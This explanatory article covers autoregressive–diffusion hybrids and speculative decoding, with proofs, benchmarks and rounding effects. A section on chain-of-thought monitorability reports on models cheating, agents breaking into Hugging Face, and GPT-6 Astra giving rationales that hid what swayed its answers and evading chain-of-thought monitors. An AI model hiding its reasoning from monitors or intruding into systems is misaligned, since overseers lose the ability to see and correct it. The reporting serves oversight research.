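# Hybrids of autoregressive and diffusion text generation, and what each does to the left-to-right trace

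## How do autoregressive and diffusion models write text, and why does the order matter?

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are autoregressive (AR), which means they generate text left to right and condition each token on all the earlier ones. A diffusion language model starts from a stretch of masked or random tokens and turns them into text over several passes, many positions at a time. Researchers have built hybrids of the two, mostly to gain speed. In some, a diffusion model drafts text and an AR model checks it. Block diffusion generates blocks of tokens left to right and uses diffusion inside each block. Other designs retrain a finished AR model as a diffusion model, or use one network for both jobs.

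The order of writing matters for more than speed, because AR models now do much of their reasoning in text. A model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and people and automated monitors read it for signs of trouble. This text is a left-to-right trace, meaning that the model produced it in reading order and never revised it. A hybrid can leave the trace exactly as the AR model would have written it, keep part of it, or replace it with text produced some other way. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each kind of model writes.

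### One token at a time

For a text x made of tokens x_1 to x_n, an AR model computes

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over texts. A network that gets every one of these conditional probabilities right gets the whole distribution right, so going left to right loses no accuracy. But it is slow, because the model has to compute a distribution for the next token, draw one token from it, append that token to the text and start again. A thousand tokens take a thousand runs of the network (forward passes), and each run has to wait for the token from the previous one.

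Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that use an operation called attention to update each token's representation with information from other tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. Attention compares the current token's query with the other tokens' keys and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. AR models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache, so each new pass computes vectors for only one new token instead of reprocessing the entire text.

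The remaining bottleneck is mostly memory traffic. To produce each token, the chip still has to read every weight of the network from memory, along with the cache. As an illustration in round figures, a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each has 16 gigabytes of weights, which a chip that reads 3 terabytes a second takes about 5.3 milliseconds to fetch. If the chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one token, at roughly two operations per weight, takes about 0.016 milliseconds. For a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and faster arithmetic wouldn't raise the model's limit of about 190 tokens a second.

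A server with many users can share one fetch of the weights among all their requests, which helps the operator but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. A single user would get an answer sooner if the model did useful work on several positions of the same text in one pass. Ten positions would raise the arithmetic to 0.16 milliseconds and leave the total time almost unchanged. Diffusion is attractive because it can use this spare capacity.

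### Many positions at once

Diffusion models first succeeded with images, where the noise is continuous. For text, the noise has to act on tokens. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes the standard framework, which pairs a forward process with a reverse one. The forward process, used only in training, corrupts real text step by step until none of it remains, and the network learns to reverse the corruption.

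In masked diffusion, each forward step t turns an unmasked token into a mask token with probability β_t and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Once masked, a token stays masked for the rest of the forward process. Training masks a random share of the tokens and has the network predict them from the rest, using a weighted cross-entropy loss.

Generation begins with a fully masked canvas, the block of positions that the model refines. In each denoising step, the network makes one pass over the canvas and computes a separate probability distribution for every masked position. The sampler picks some of these positions, often those where the network is most confident, draws a token for each, and leaves the others masked for later steps. Once a position has a token, it usually keeps it, because the forward process changes tokens only into masks, so reversing it never swaps one word for another. Some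 samplers get around this by re-masking tokens that look doubtful.

Uniform-noise diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with random other tokens instead of masks. With a vocabulary of K tokens, each forward step changes a token into any particular other token with probability β_t/K, and after enough steps the text is random. Because the forward process can turn any token into any other, the reverse process can overwrite any position at any step. Yu and colleagues also describe mixtures of mask noise and uniform noise, which are meant to let the model correct its earlier errors.

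Diffusion models of this kind usually drop causal attention and let every position draw on all the others, to its left and right. The network can then use a word at the end of a sentence when it fills in the beginning. But a change at one position alters the keys and values at all the others, so the ordinary key-value cache stops working and each step has to process every position. Yu and colleagues report that, without further optimisation, these models are no faster in practice than AR models. With optimisation, they can be faster. The survey gives speeds of about 1,000 tokens a second for two commercial models, Inception Labs' Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion. That is ten times the speed of AR counterparts, with comparable scores on code and mathematics.

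### What goes wrong when a model fills positions separately

Diffusion loses accuracy by filling several positions in the same pass. Abandoning reading order does not, in principle, reduce accuracy, because the chain rule works in any order. A perfect masked model that filled one position per pass would sample from exactly the right distribution, whatever order it used.

Suppose a sequence has two masked positions, and the only possible completions are "New York" and "Los Angeles", which are equally likely. (Treat each word as one token.) The network gives "New" and "Los" half the probability each in the first position, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Both distributions are correct. But if the sampler draws both words at once, it draws them independently, so each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, including "New Angeles" and "Los York".

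| Text | Correct probability | Both words in one pass | One word per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The network made no error, but half the output is nonsense because the sampler used p(x_1) · p(x_2) where it needed p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those two distributions equals the mutual information between the positions, which measures how much knowing one word reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is one bit. A second pass fixes the problem. After the sampler chooses "New", the network runs again with "New" as input and gives "York" all the probability.

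Parallel sampling causes more errors when the choice is more open. If the context favours New York at 99 to 1, independent draws produce a mixed-up city name only about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). Samplers therefore tend to start with the positions where one token is much more likely than the others. Speed also varies with the kind of text for this reason. Boilerplate code leaves few real choices, so a model can fill in many of its tokens at once with little risk.

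Using fewer denoising steps saves forward passes but adds independence error. A canvas of 256 tokens filled in 256 steps has no independence error, but it needs as many forward passes as an AR model. With 32 steps, the model fills in eight tokens per forward pass (TPF), and it guesses each of the eight independently. Uniform noise helps a little because a later step can repair "New Angeles", but the repair takes another pass. In one family of hybrids, an AR model instead checks the drafted tokens under a rule that cancels the error completely.

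### What the order gives to a reader

In an AR model, the order of the text is also the order of the computation, and much current safety practice relies on this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI laboratories and several safety organisations, sets out the usual argument.

In a transformer, information moves upward through the layers. A token's representation in layer 20 can draw on what layer 19 computed for earlier tokens, but layer 3 never receives a result from layer 20. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. However long the text gets, a chain of computation that never passes through a written token can be no longer than the stack of layers. The length of the longest such chain is the model's opaque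 serial depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written tokens to a scratchpad on which a person works out a hard sum.

If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can supply, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical premise that people can by default understand what the model writes there, because pretraining on human text gives it a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. They call the two premises together the externalized reasoning property. They also distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, which holds only for hard tasks, from the *propensity* to do it, which models often show on easy tasks too but which training could remove. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak cites work from METR (an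 organisation that evaluates AI models) and Google DeepMind in which chains of thought became more faithful as tasks got harder. He thinks researchers have overstated the case against faithfulness by testing on problems that models can solve without writing anything down.

The argument has gaps, and Korbak and colleagues point out most of them. Even if some of the reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part may not. A model could in theory give words private meanings. And some harmful actions may take so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write any of it down.

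Still, monitoring chains of thought has worked fairly well in practice. Models that cheat on a task have often said so in their chain of thought beforehand. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, a bad result looks much the same from outside whether the model failed or chose to fail. Chains of thought also mattered in the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led the investigation by the nonprofit Redwood Research, as saying that the lack of such transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

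Korbak and colleagues worry about new architectures, but the ones they cite reason in continuous vectors between tokens. Diffusion models fall between those and autoregressive models. Each denoising step is another full pass of the network, so a model that refines one canvas for fifty steps can carry out a chain of computation fifty times as long as its stack of layers before anyone sees the finished text. In the designs above, each step passes a canvas of tokens to the next, and a developer could log every version. The finished text doesn't show this history. A masked model may settle the answer at the bottom of the canvas before it fills in the reasons above, and with uniform noise, a word can influence the rest of the text at the fifth step and be gone by the twelfth.

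When an AR model writes its reasons before its answer, it can't condition those reasons on the written answer. This constraint is weaker than it sounds, because the model's activations could already determine the answer before it writes the first word.

### An unchanged trace can still be a poor one

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how a chain of thought can lose its value for reasons unrelated to diffusion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. For each test, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then has a separate monitor model judge one specific point about how Astra behaved. For instance, the testers slip a hint into a problem, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint swayed the answer. When the monitor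 saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

According to OpenAI's analysis, most of the drop comes from chains of thought that are shorter, less informative, and quite often empty or nearly empty. The gap is much smaller when Astra writes longer ones. It remains in a couple of environments, where a planted change shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that change.

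The card also bears on the necessity argument. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models could, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also better at following instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as alternating capitals. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. The argument of Korbak and colleagues therefore seems to hold for hard tasks, but fewer tasks now count as hard. The evidence on evasion also needs some care because, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses, it comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to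 evade its monitors.

People disagree about what caused the drop. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", a technique that lengthens the hidden chain of computation by running the same layers several times before the model emits a token. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" without denying that OpenAI had used the technique, and Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to more intelligent models rather than architecture. The system card says only that architectural changes don't specifically explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and leaves open what explains the gain in unwritten reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) listed "some architectural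 changes" and lower perplexity (better prediction of text) in the base model among the things that improve such reasoning. Its researchers call their measures imperfect proxies but expect models to get harder to monitor as they scale. The next release fits that expectation. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

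A hybrid's exact copy of an AR model's output is therefore only as useful to a monitor as the original. If the AR model leaves its chain of thought empty, a faster hybrid that preserves the text will leave it empty too.

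## What does "lossless" mean when a diffusion model takes part?

Researchers call a hybrid lossless if its text has exactly the same distribution as the output of a particular AR model, the reference model. In these hybrids, the diffusion model only suggests text. The AR model checks the suggestions, and a short rule determines which ones to keep and what to write in place of the rest. The rule is older than these hybrids and works with almost any source of suggestions.

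This sense of "lossless" comes from speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues developed independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). A fast drafter proposes the next few tokens. The verifier, which is the reference model, then makes one forward pass over the text and the draft. Because the verifier's attention is causal, this pass gives its distribution at every drafted position, conditioned on everything to the left. Checking a short draft takes about as long as generating one token, because memory traffic takes up most of the time in both cases.

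### The rule and its proof

At a given position, let p(x) be the verifier's probability for token x and q(x) the drafter's. (Some papers, including that of Chen and colleagues, swap the letters.) The drafter draws a token x from q, and the verifier accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

If the verifier rejects x, the sampler draws a replacement from the normalised positive part of p minus q:

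r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y))

After accepting a token, the sampler applies the same test to the next drafted token. After rejecting one, it discards the rest of the draft, which was conditioned on the rejected token. If it accepts the whole draft, the verifier pass has already computed p for the next position, so the sampler draws one more token from p. A draft of k tokens therefore yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens per verifier pass.

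To see that the output follows p, add up the two ways in which x can appear. The probability that the drafter proposes x and the verifier accepts it is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Summing over all tokens gives the overall acceptance rate, α = Σ_y min(p(y), q(y)), so a rejection has probability 1 − α. The denominator of r is also 1 − α, because max(0, p − q) = p − min(p, q) and p sums to 1. The probability that x appears as a replacement is therefore

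(1 − α) · r(x) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

The two add up to p(x), and q has dropped out.

For example, suppose the target model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the drafter gives them q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The drafter proposes A half as often as the target model would, and B twice as often.

| Token | p | q | Chance of acceptance | Share from accepted drafts | Share from replacements | Output |
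|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The verifier accepts 70% of the drafts. Every rejected draft is B, and its replacement is always A, the only token to which the drafter gave too little probability. Drawing the replacement from p instead of r would give an output distribution of (0.48, 0.39, 0.13), which is still biased towards the drafter's distribution. Leviathan and colleagues point out that a version of ordinary rejection sampling does allow a fresh draw from p, but its stricter test would accept only 50% of the drafts here.

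Each committed token becomes context for the next, so the result extends from single tokens to whole texts. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves this. The result also holds under sampling settings such as temperature, provided that the sampler applies them to p before the test. The reference is therefore a model together with its sampling settings.

A bad drafter slows the method down but doesn't change its output distribution. The acceptance rate α equals one minus the total variation distance between p and q (half the sum of their absolute differences), so it measures how much the two distributions overlap. If α were 0.7 at every position, a four-token draft would yield about 2.8 tokens per verifier pass. Even a bigram table, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, can speed up generation. Leviathan and colleagues used one to draft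 for an 11-billion-parameter translation model and got an acceptance rate of about 20%, enough for an expected speed-up of 1.25 times.

### Which q does a diffusion drafter have?

Leviathan and colleagues already mentioned non-autoregressive drafters, which propose the whole draft in one call. With a diffusion drafter, the rule removes the independence error that produced "New Angeles". Suppose the drafter has proposed "New" and the verifier has accepted it. At the next position, q still gives "York" and "Angeles" half the probability each, but the verifier's p takes "New" into account and gives "York" all of it. The verifier therefore always accepts "York" and always replaces "Angeles" with "York", so half of the proposals for the second word are wasted.

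The proof assumes, however, that q is the distribution the drafted token was actually sampled from, given the text to its left. *LoopSpec* (2026) accordingly states the guarantee for any "valid" proposal distribution. A drafter that fills all its positions in one pass has such a q available, but one that fills them over several denoising steps, in any order, may not.

Suppose such a drafter picks the second word first, "York" or "Angeles" with probability 0.5 each, and then adds the first word that fits. Suppose also that after "New", the verifier gives "York" a probability of 0.6 and "Jersey" 0.4. If the sampler uses the recorded 0.5 as q, it always accepts "York", because 0.6 is larger than 0.5. But whenever this drafter's first word is "New", its second word is "York", so the correct q is 1 and the verifier should accept "York" only 60% of the time. With the wrong q, "New Jersey" never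 appears, so the method is not lossless even though it seems to follow the rule.

A cruder rule avoids the problem by not using the drafter's probabilities. The sampler draws a token from p at each position and continues as long as its draws match the draft. Every output token is therefore drawn from the verifier's distribution, however the draft was produced. (This is the ordinary rule with q set to 1 for the proposed token.) The acceptance rate falls to Σ p(x) · q(x), which is 0.37 in the three-token example instead of 0.7.

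### The same distribution or the same text

Under random sampling, a lossless method preserves the distribution of texts, not any particular text. In the three-token example, the output is always A when the drafter proposes A, and is equally likely to be A or B when the drafter proposes B. With a different drafter, the same random seed may produce a different text, but A still comes up 60% of the time over many runs. Monitoring depends on these frequencies, so if a monitor that reads only the text flags 3% of the reference model's answers to some prompt, it will also flag 3% of the hybrid's answers, apart from chance variation.

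At temperature 0, the distinction disappears because greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so p puts all its weight on that token. The verifier accepts a drafted token only if it matches, and otherwise writes the most probable token itself. In exact arithmetic, the output is therefore identical to the reference model's text. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) therefore defines equivalence as the same tokens under greedy decoding and the same distribution at any higher temperature.

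Greedy equivalence is much easier to check, because a single differing token disproves it. But a greedy test skips the random acceptance and the draw from r, so a faulty program could pass it and still sample from the wrong distribution. The greedy acceptance rule also gives the wrong distribution when used for sampling. In the example, a sampler that accepted only the verifier's top token, and otherwise drew from p, would write A 72% of the time instead of 60%.

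### Checking the draft as a block

The rule above stops at the first rejection, even when the later tokens would have made the draft as a whole quite plausible. Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues showed in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) that this throws away more than it has to. Their alternative, block verification, carries a running score along the draft:

a_i = min(1, a_(i−1) · p_i/q_i), with a_0 = 1

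Here p_i and q_i are the two probabilities of the i-th drafted token. The score a_i is the chance that the first i tokens are kept, averaged over the draft's possible continuations. A later token to which the drafter gave too little probability can now offset an earlier one to which it gave too much. The sampler keeps the longest stretch that passes and draws the next token from a residual in which a_i · p replaces p.

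Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a two-token language. At every position, the verifier gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, while the drafter gives A 2/3 and B 1/3.

| Draft | How often the drafter writes it | Average tokens kept, tokenwise | Average tokens kept, as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| AB | 2/9 | 1 | 2 |
| BA | 2/9 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| BB | 1/9 | 2 | 2 |
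| All drafts | | 10/9 | 11/9 |

The gain comes from AB drafts, where token-by-token checking rejects the A half of the time. Block checking always keeps both tokens, because the draft's score is 1/2 after A but rises back to 1 after B. AA drafts do worse than before, because the sampler drops both tokens and writes B three times out of four. The output is still correct, since the first token is A with probability 1/9 from surviving AA drafts plus 2/9 from AB drafts, which makes 1/3.

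Sun and colleagues prove that block verification preserves the reference distribution, and that no other exact rule that fits into the same loop produces more tokens on average. In their experiments, speed-ups were 5% to 8% larger than with tokenwise checking. Training the drafter for block verification can increase the gain. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2026) did this with diffusion drafters in *BV Loss*, and the verifier accepted 13% to 21% more tokens per call than after standard training.

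### Rounding

All of this holds in exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics". Computers round, and a graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles five positions at once than when it handles one. The logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) then differ slightly. Under greedy decoding, a tiny difference can swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied, and the texts can differ from that token on.

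Rounding has a large effect if one counts identical texts. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (2026), Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets tested Orthrus, a hybrid in which a diffusion component drafts and a frozen AR model verifies. They compared its greedy answers to 1,190 prompts, up to 128 tokens each, with those of the AR model alone. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, 45% of the answers were identical. In float16, which is a little more precise, 87% were, and in float32 all 1,190 were. Only the precision changed, so rounding caused the mismatches, not the verification rule. Open-ended text matched least often. In bfloat16, 11% of English poems were identical, compared with 88% of English grammar corrections.

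*FACT* (2026) shows why rare disagreements lead to so many different texts. When both methods continued from the same preceding text in bfloat16, they agreed at 12,672 of 12,800 positions, or 99%. All 128 disagreements occurred at near-ties, about 92% of them exact. If each token independently had a 1% chance of differing, only about 28% of texts would still match after 128 tokens. At that rate, a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens would almost certainly differ somewhere.

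However, ordinary AR decoding has the same problem. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B one token at a time and used its greedy text as the reference. Verifying four guessed tokens per pass changed 60% of 150 outputs. Running the plain model on four prompts at once, as a busy server might, changed 69%, and padding the prompts to a convenient length changed 68%. Repeating the reference run exactly changed nothing. A user who gets different text from a lossless hybrid might therefore also have got different text from the original model because other people were using the server.

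Khan and R also tried to remove the differences. Recomputing the cache whenever the top two tokens were close restored the reference text in all 100 test cases, but it took 7.2 passes per token. Plain decoding takes one, so this defeats the purpose of drafting. Giving every pass the same width took only 0.75 passes per token and made drafted and undrafted text identical, but both still differed from the one-token-at-a-time text on 66 of 100 prompts. The percentages may not carry over to other setups, since they come from one GPU and small models, but the mechanism is general.

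Someone who reads the trace probably needn't worry much about this. Every first divergence that Khan and R saw was at a position where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other, so the reference model's top token was less than one and a half times as probable as the second. At a temperature of 1, the reference model would often have picked the second token itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) calls token identity a poor standard for "unchanged" for a similar reason. But Koziev and colleagues didn't test long reasoning or tool use, where a single changed word could lead to a different action.

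Bugs can also be wrongly blamed on rounding. An implementation must trim caches, keep batches aligned and stop at the right token, and a mistake in any of these changes the distribution. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* found existing batch systems that fail the greedy test outright. Running the comparison in float32 helps to distinguish bugs from rounding, because differences caused by rounding should nearly vanish and those caused by bugs should not. In *FACT*, the float32 texts agreed at all 52,224 positions tested. Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of losslessness. In bfloat16, Orthrus scored slightly higher than its reference model on grade-school mathematics (42.4% against 40.0%), although most of its texts differed in the separate matching test. Koziev and colleagues ask anyone who claims losslessness to state the criterion and the numerical precision.

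### Three questions to ask of any hybrid

A lossless method keeps the reference model's distribution, but a reader of the trace may also care about how the text came about. These questions separate the properties:

1. Does the output follow the distribution of a named reference model?
2. Does the method commit text left to right, and in what unit?
3. Does anything besides committed text pass between steps and affect the output?

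The reference model matters because papers use "lossless" relative to different models. *Free Draft-and-Verification* (2025) uses it for a method that reproduces a diffusion model's own slower decoding, which doesn't require an AR model. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026), by Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, keeps a set of AR weights frozen, drafts with additional diffusion weights, and verifies with the AR weights alone, so the reference is the frozen AR model. If training has changed the verifier's weights, a hybrid can match its verifier perfectly and still write differently from the model it started as.

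Committing a token means fixing it permanently and building on it. Exact speculative decoding commits several tokens per pass, but the unit of commitment is still the single token, because each one is distributed according to p given everything to its left. Other designs commit a whole block at a time, with no fixed order inside it.

The last question is whether the sampler carries information that a reader of the text would miss. An AR model carries its key-value cache from one step to the next, but anyone with the text and the weights can recompute it (up to rounding). Speculative decoding adds a draft, and the sampler discards the rejected part. Any information that shaped the draft affects only q, and the output distribution doesn't depend on q. This holds even under block verification, where the acceptance of an early token depends on tokens drafted after it.

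Ordinary AR decoding and exact speculative decoding therefore pass on all three counts. Other methods pass on some and fail on others:

| Method | Follows a named AR reference model? | Commits text left to right? | Carries anything else between steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AR decoding | Yes, itself | Yes, by the token | No |
| Exact speculative decoding | Yes, the verifier | Yes, by the token | No |
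| Speculative decoding with a lenient check | No | Yes, by the token | No |
| Masked diffusion without re-masking | No | No | No |
| AR model that also passes continuous vectors forward | Yes, itself | Yes, by the token | Yes |

*VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a lenient check. A slimmed-down version of the verifier may approve drafted tokens or write its own, and the full verifier handles only the uncertain ones. The text is still written from left to right, but it no longer follows the full verifier's distribution. Masked diffusion without re-masking hides no discarded words, although it writes out of order. An AR model that passes continuous vectors from one token to the next writes in reading order, but part of its reasoning may never appear in the text.

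## How does a diffusion drafter speed up an autoregressive model?

The acceptance rule determines the distribution of a lossless hybrid's text but not how fast the text is generated. Speed depends on how long a draft takes and how much of it the verifier keeps. A diffusion drafter is fast because it proposes a whole block at once, but for the same reason its guesses tend to get worse towards the end of the block. Much of the research on these drafters aims to improve the later guesses without slowing down drafting.

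### One cycle

*DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) describes a design that several later methods build on. The verifier reads the prompt and generates one token as usual. The drafter receives this token, called the anchor, followed by 15 masks, and fills all the masks in a single denoising step. The verifier then makes one pass over the anchor and the 15 proposals. The sampler keeps the longest run of proposals that passes the acceptance test, discards the rest, and adds one token from the verifier, which becomes the next anchor.

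Suppose the anchor is "The" and a shorter draft continues "train leaves at noon". If the verifier accepts "train" and "leaves" but replaces "at" with "before", the cycle produces three tokens in one verifier pass. The verifier also discards "noon", and the next draft starts from "before".

The DFlash drafter is small, with five layers and about a billion parameters for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, according to *DScale* (2026). It can guess well because it uses the verifier's hidden states as well as the text. It takes these states from five of the verifier's layers, compresses them, and inserts them among the keys and values of each of its own layers. The hidden states of a large AR model already carry information about several tokens to come, so the drafter mostly has to extract it. A five-layer drafter without this input gave speed-ups of only two to three times.

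Most of these diffusion drafters use a single denoising step, so they never revise anything. Extra steps take more time than they save. Sandler, Christopher and colleagues (2025) found in *SpecDiff-2* that, with their much larger drafters, more steps improved predictions only slightly, while drafting time grew in proportion to the number of steps. A single step also avoids the problem of the wrong q, because the distribution the sampler draws each token from is available.

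### Why the drafts are cheap

If a cycle gains τ tokens on average, counting the one that the verifier adds, the time per token is

L = (T_draft + T_verify) / τ

An AR drafter needs one pass for each drafted token, so T_draft grows with the length of the draft. It has to be very shallow to stay fast. EAGLE-3, the AR drafter that most of these papers use for comparison, has one layer. A diffusion drafter needs only one pass for a block of any reasonable length, so it can have more layers and still be fast. The five-layer DFlash drafter proposes 16 tokens in less time than EAGLE-3 takes for eight.

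When Qwen3-8B solved grade-school maths problems with greedy decoding, DFlash produced 6.54 tokens per cycle and ran 5.15 times as fast as the verifier alone. Each cycle therefore took about 1.27 times as long as the verifier takes to generate one token by itself. EAGLE-3 produced 3.23 tokens per cycle and ran 1.94 times as fast as the verifier alone, so its cycle took about 1.66 times as long as a single verifier token.

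At equal depth, a diffusion drafter guesses less accurately than an AR drafter but gives a larger speed-up because it drafts faster. Chen, Liang and Liu built an AR version of their drafter with the same five layers and the same access to the verifier's hidden states. With blocks of eight, the AR version gained more tokens per cycle on the maths problems (4.8 against 4.2) but achieved a smaller speed-up (2.4 against 3.3). The pattern was the same on chat and code.

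Because drafting is so fast, verification takes most of the remaining time. When *DScale* profiled DFlash with 16 concurrent requests, the verifier took 83.3% of the GPU time and the drafter 10.9%. Further gains have to come mainly from getting more tokens accepted in each verifier pass, or from not checking tokens that are likely to be rejected.

### Do errors build up along the draft?

A drafter that fills all its positions at once has the "New Angeles" problem. To measure how much this matters, Cheng, Yu and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek retrained DFlash and EAGLE-3 on the same data to draft seven tokens for Qwen3-4B (*DSpark*, 2026). At each position, they counted how often the verifier accepted a token when it had already accepted all the earlier ones. On chat, DFlash's acceptance fell from 72% at the first position to 63% at the last, while EAGLE-3's rose from 53% to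 74%. On code, DFlash's fell from 87% to 78%. Part of EAGLE-3's rise probably comes from selection, because drafts accepted that far tend to be in predictable passages. DFlash's acceptance fell even though the same selection helps it.

DFlash still gained more tokens per cycle on chat, because a rejected first token wastes the whole draft. If acceptance changed linearly from the first position to the last, DFlash would gain about 3.1 tokens per cycle and EAGLE-3 about 2.3. The measured averages were 2.95 for DFlash and 2.40 for EAGLE-3.

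The retraining also shrank DFlash's lead. Over nine benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, DFlash averaged 4.07 tokens per cycle and EAGLE-3 averaged 3.80, whereas the original comparison showed a twofold difference. With Gemma4-12B as the verifier, EAGLE-3 produced more tokens per cycle than DFlash on all nine. These tests limited drafts to seven tokens, so DFlash could not use its long blocks, but the results suggest that much of its original advantage in accepted length came from training data and draft length.

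Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue almost the reverse in *Draft with Diffusion, Verify with Autoregressive Models*. Their system, DEER, is based on the claim that AR drafters accumulate uncertainty. An AR drafter conditions each token on its own unverified guesses, so a small early deviation can grow until the verifier rejects everything. A diffusion drafter doesn't condition on its earlier guesses, so it can't amplify their errors.

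That is true of the draft as text, but it matters much less for acceptance. The seventh token counts only if the verifier has accepted the first six, in which case an AR drafter was conditioning on the right words. (EAGLE-3 also feeds its own hidden states forward, and these could drift, but the measurements above show no decline from this.) The diffusion drafter has to guess the seventh token without knowing the six before it. In DEER's formula, the mismatch at a given depth depends on how well a distribution conditioned only on the accepted prefix matches one conditioned on the prefix and all the tokens in between.

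DEER emphasizes that the verifier sometimes accepted 32 drafted tokens in a row, compared with a maximum of seven or eight for EAGLE-3. Those maximums probably reflect how many tokens each drafter was set to draft, so the averages are a better comparison. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the verifier on four code benchmarks, DEER averaged 5.03 accepted tokens and EAGLE-3 averaged 3.05.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues also found that accepted lengths become steadily rarer up to about 30 tokens and then more common again near the limit, which they take as support for their claim. However, a similar spike in *ReAnchor* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler explanation. The verifier accepted DFlash's entire draft in 16.4% of cycles on competition maths and 12.7% on code. Drafts that might have continued to match beyond the end of the block are all counted at the block's full length. This effect probably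 explains at least part of DEER's spike.

Both sets of results make sense if some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. DEER's tests were mostly on code, where a parallel drafter can often get a long stretch right without conditioning each word on the earlier ones in its draft. On maths, DEER averaged 2.47 accepted tokens against EAGLE-3's 2.18, though DEER's developers describe the drafter used there as only partly trained.

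### Training the drafter to agree with its verifier

Researchers call this "alignment", but here the word only means that the drafter's probabilities match the verifier's.

This line of work began with SpecDiff, which replaced the AR drafter in speculative decoding with a masked diffusion model, without aligning it with the verifier. Sandler and colleagues used SpecDiff as a baseline, and it sped up generation on competition maths problems 3.19 times with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. But a diffusion model learns to fill gaps in whole texts, so it can write a draft that reads well while assigning the wrong probabilities to individual tokens.

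SpecDiff-2 uses two large drafters, DiffuCoder-7B for Qwen2.5 verifiers and DiffuLLaMA-7B for LLaMA-2 verifiers. It fine-tunes them with a method called streak-distillation, which takes text written by the verifier and maximises

Σ_m Π_(j≤m) q_j(x_j)

Here q_j(x_j) is the probability that the drafter gives to the verifier's j-th token. The sum is the expected number of draft tokens that match the verifier's before the first mismatch, so training rewards getting several tokens right in a row. Ordinary distillation, which targets the next token, mostly improved the early positions. At later positions, acceptance was on average 3.2 times as high with streak-distillation. The fine-tuning took at most 75 GPU-hours and made generation about 30% faster.

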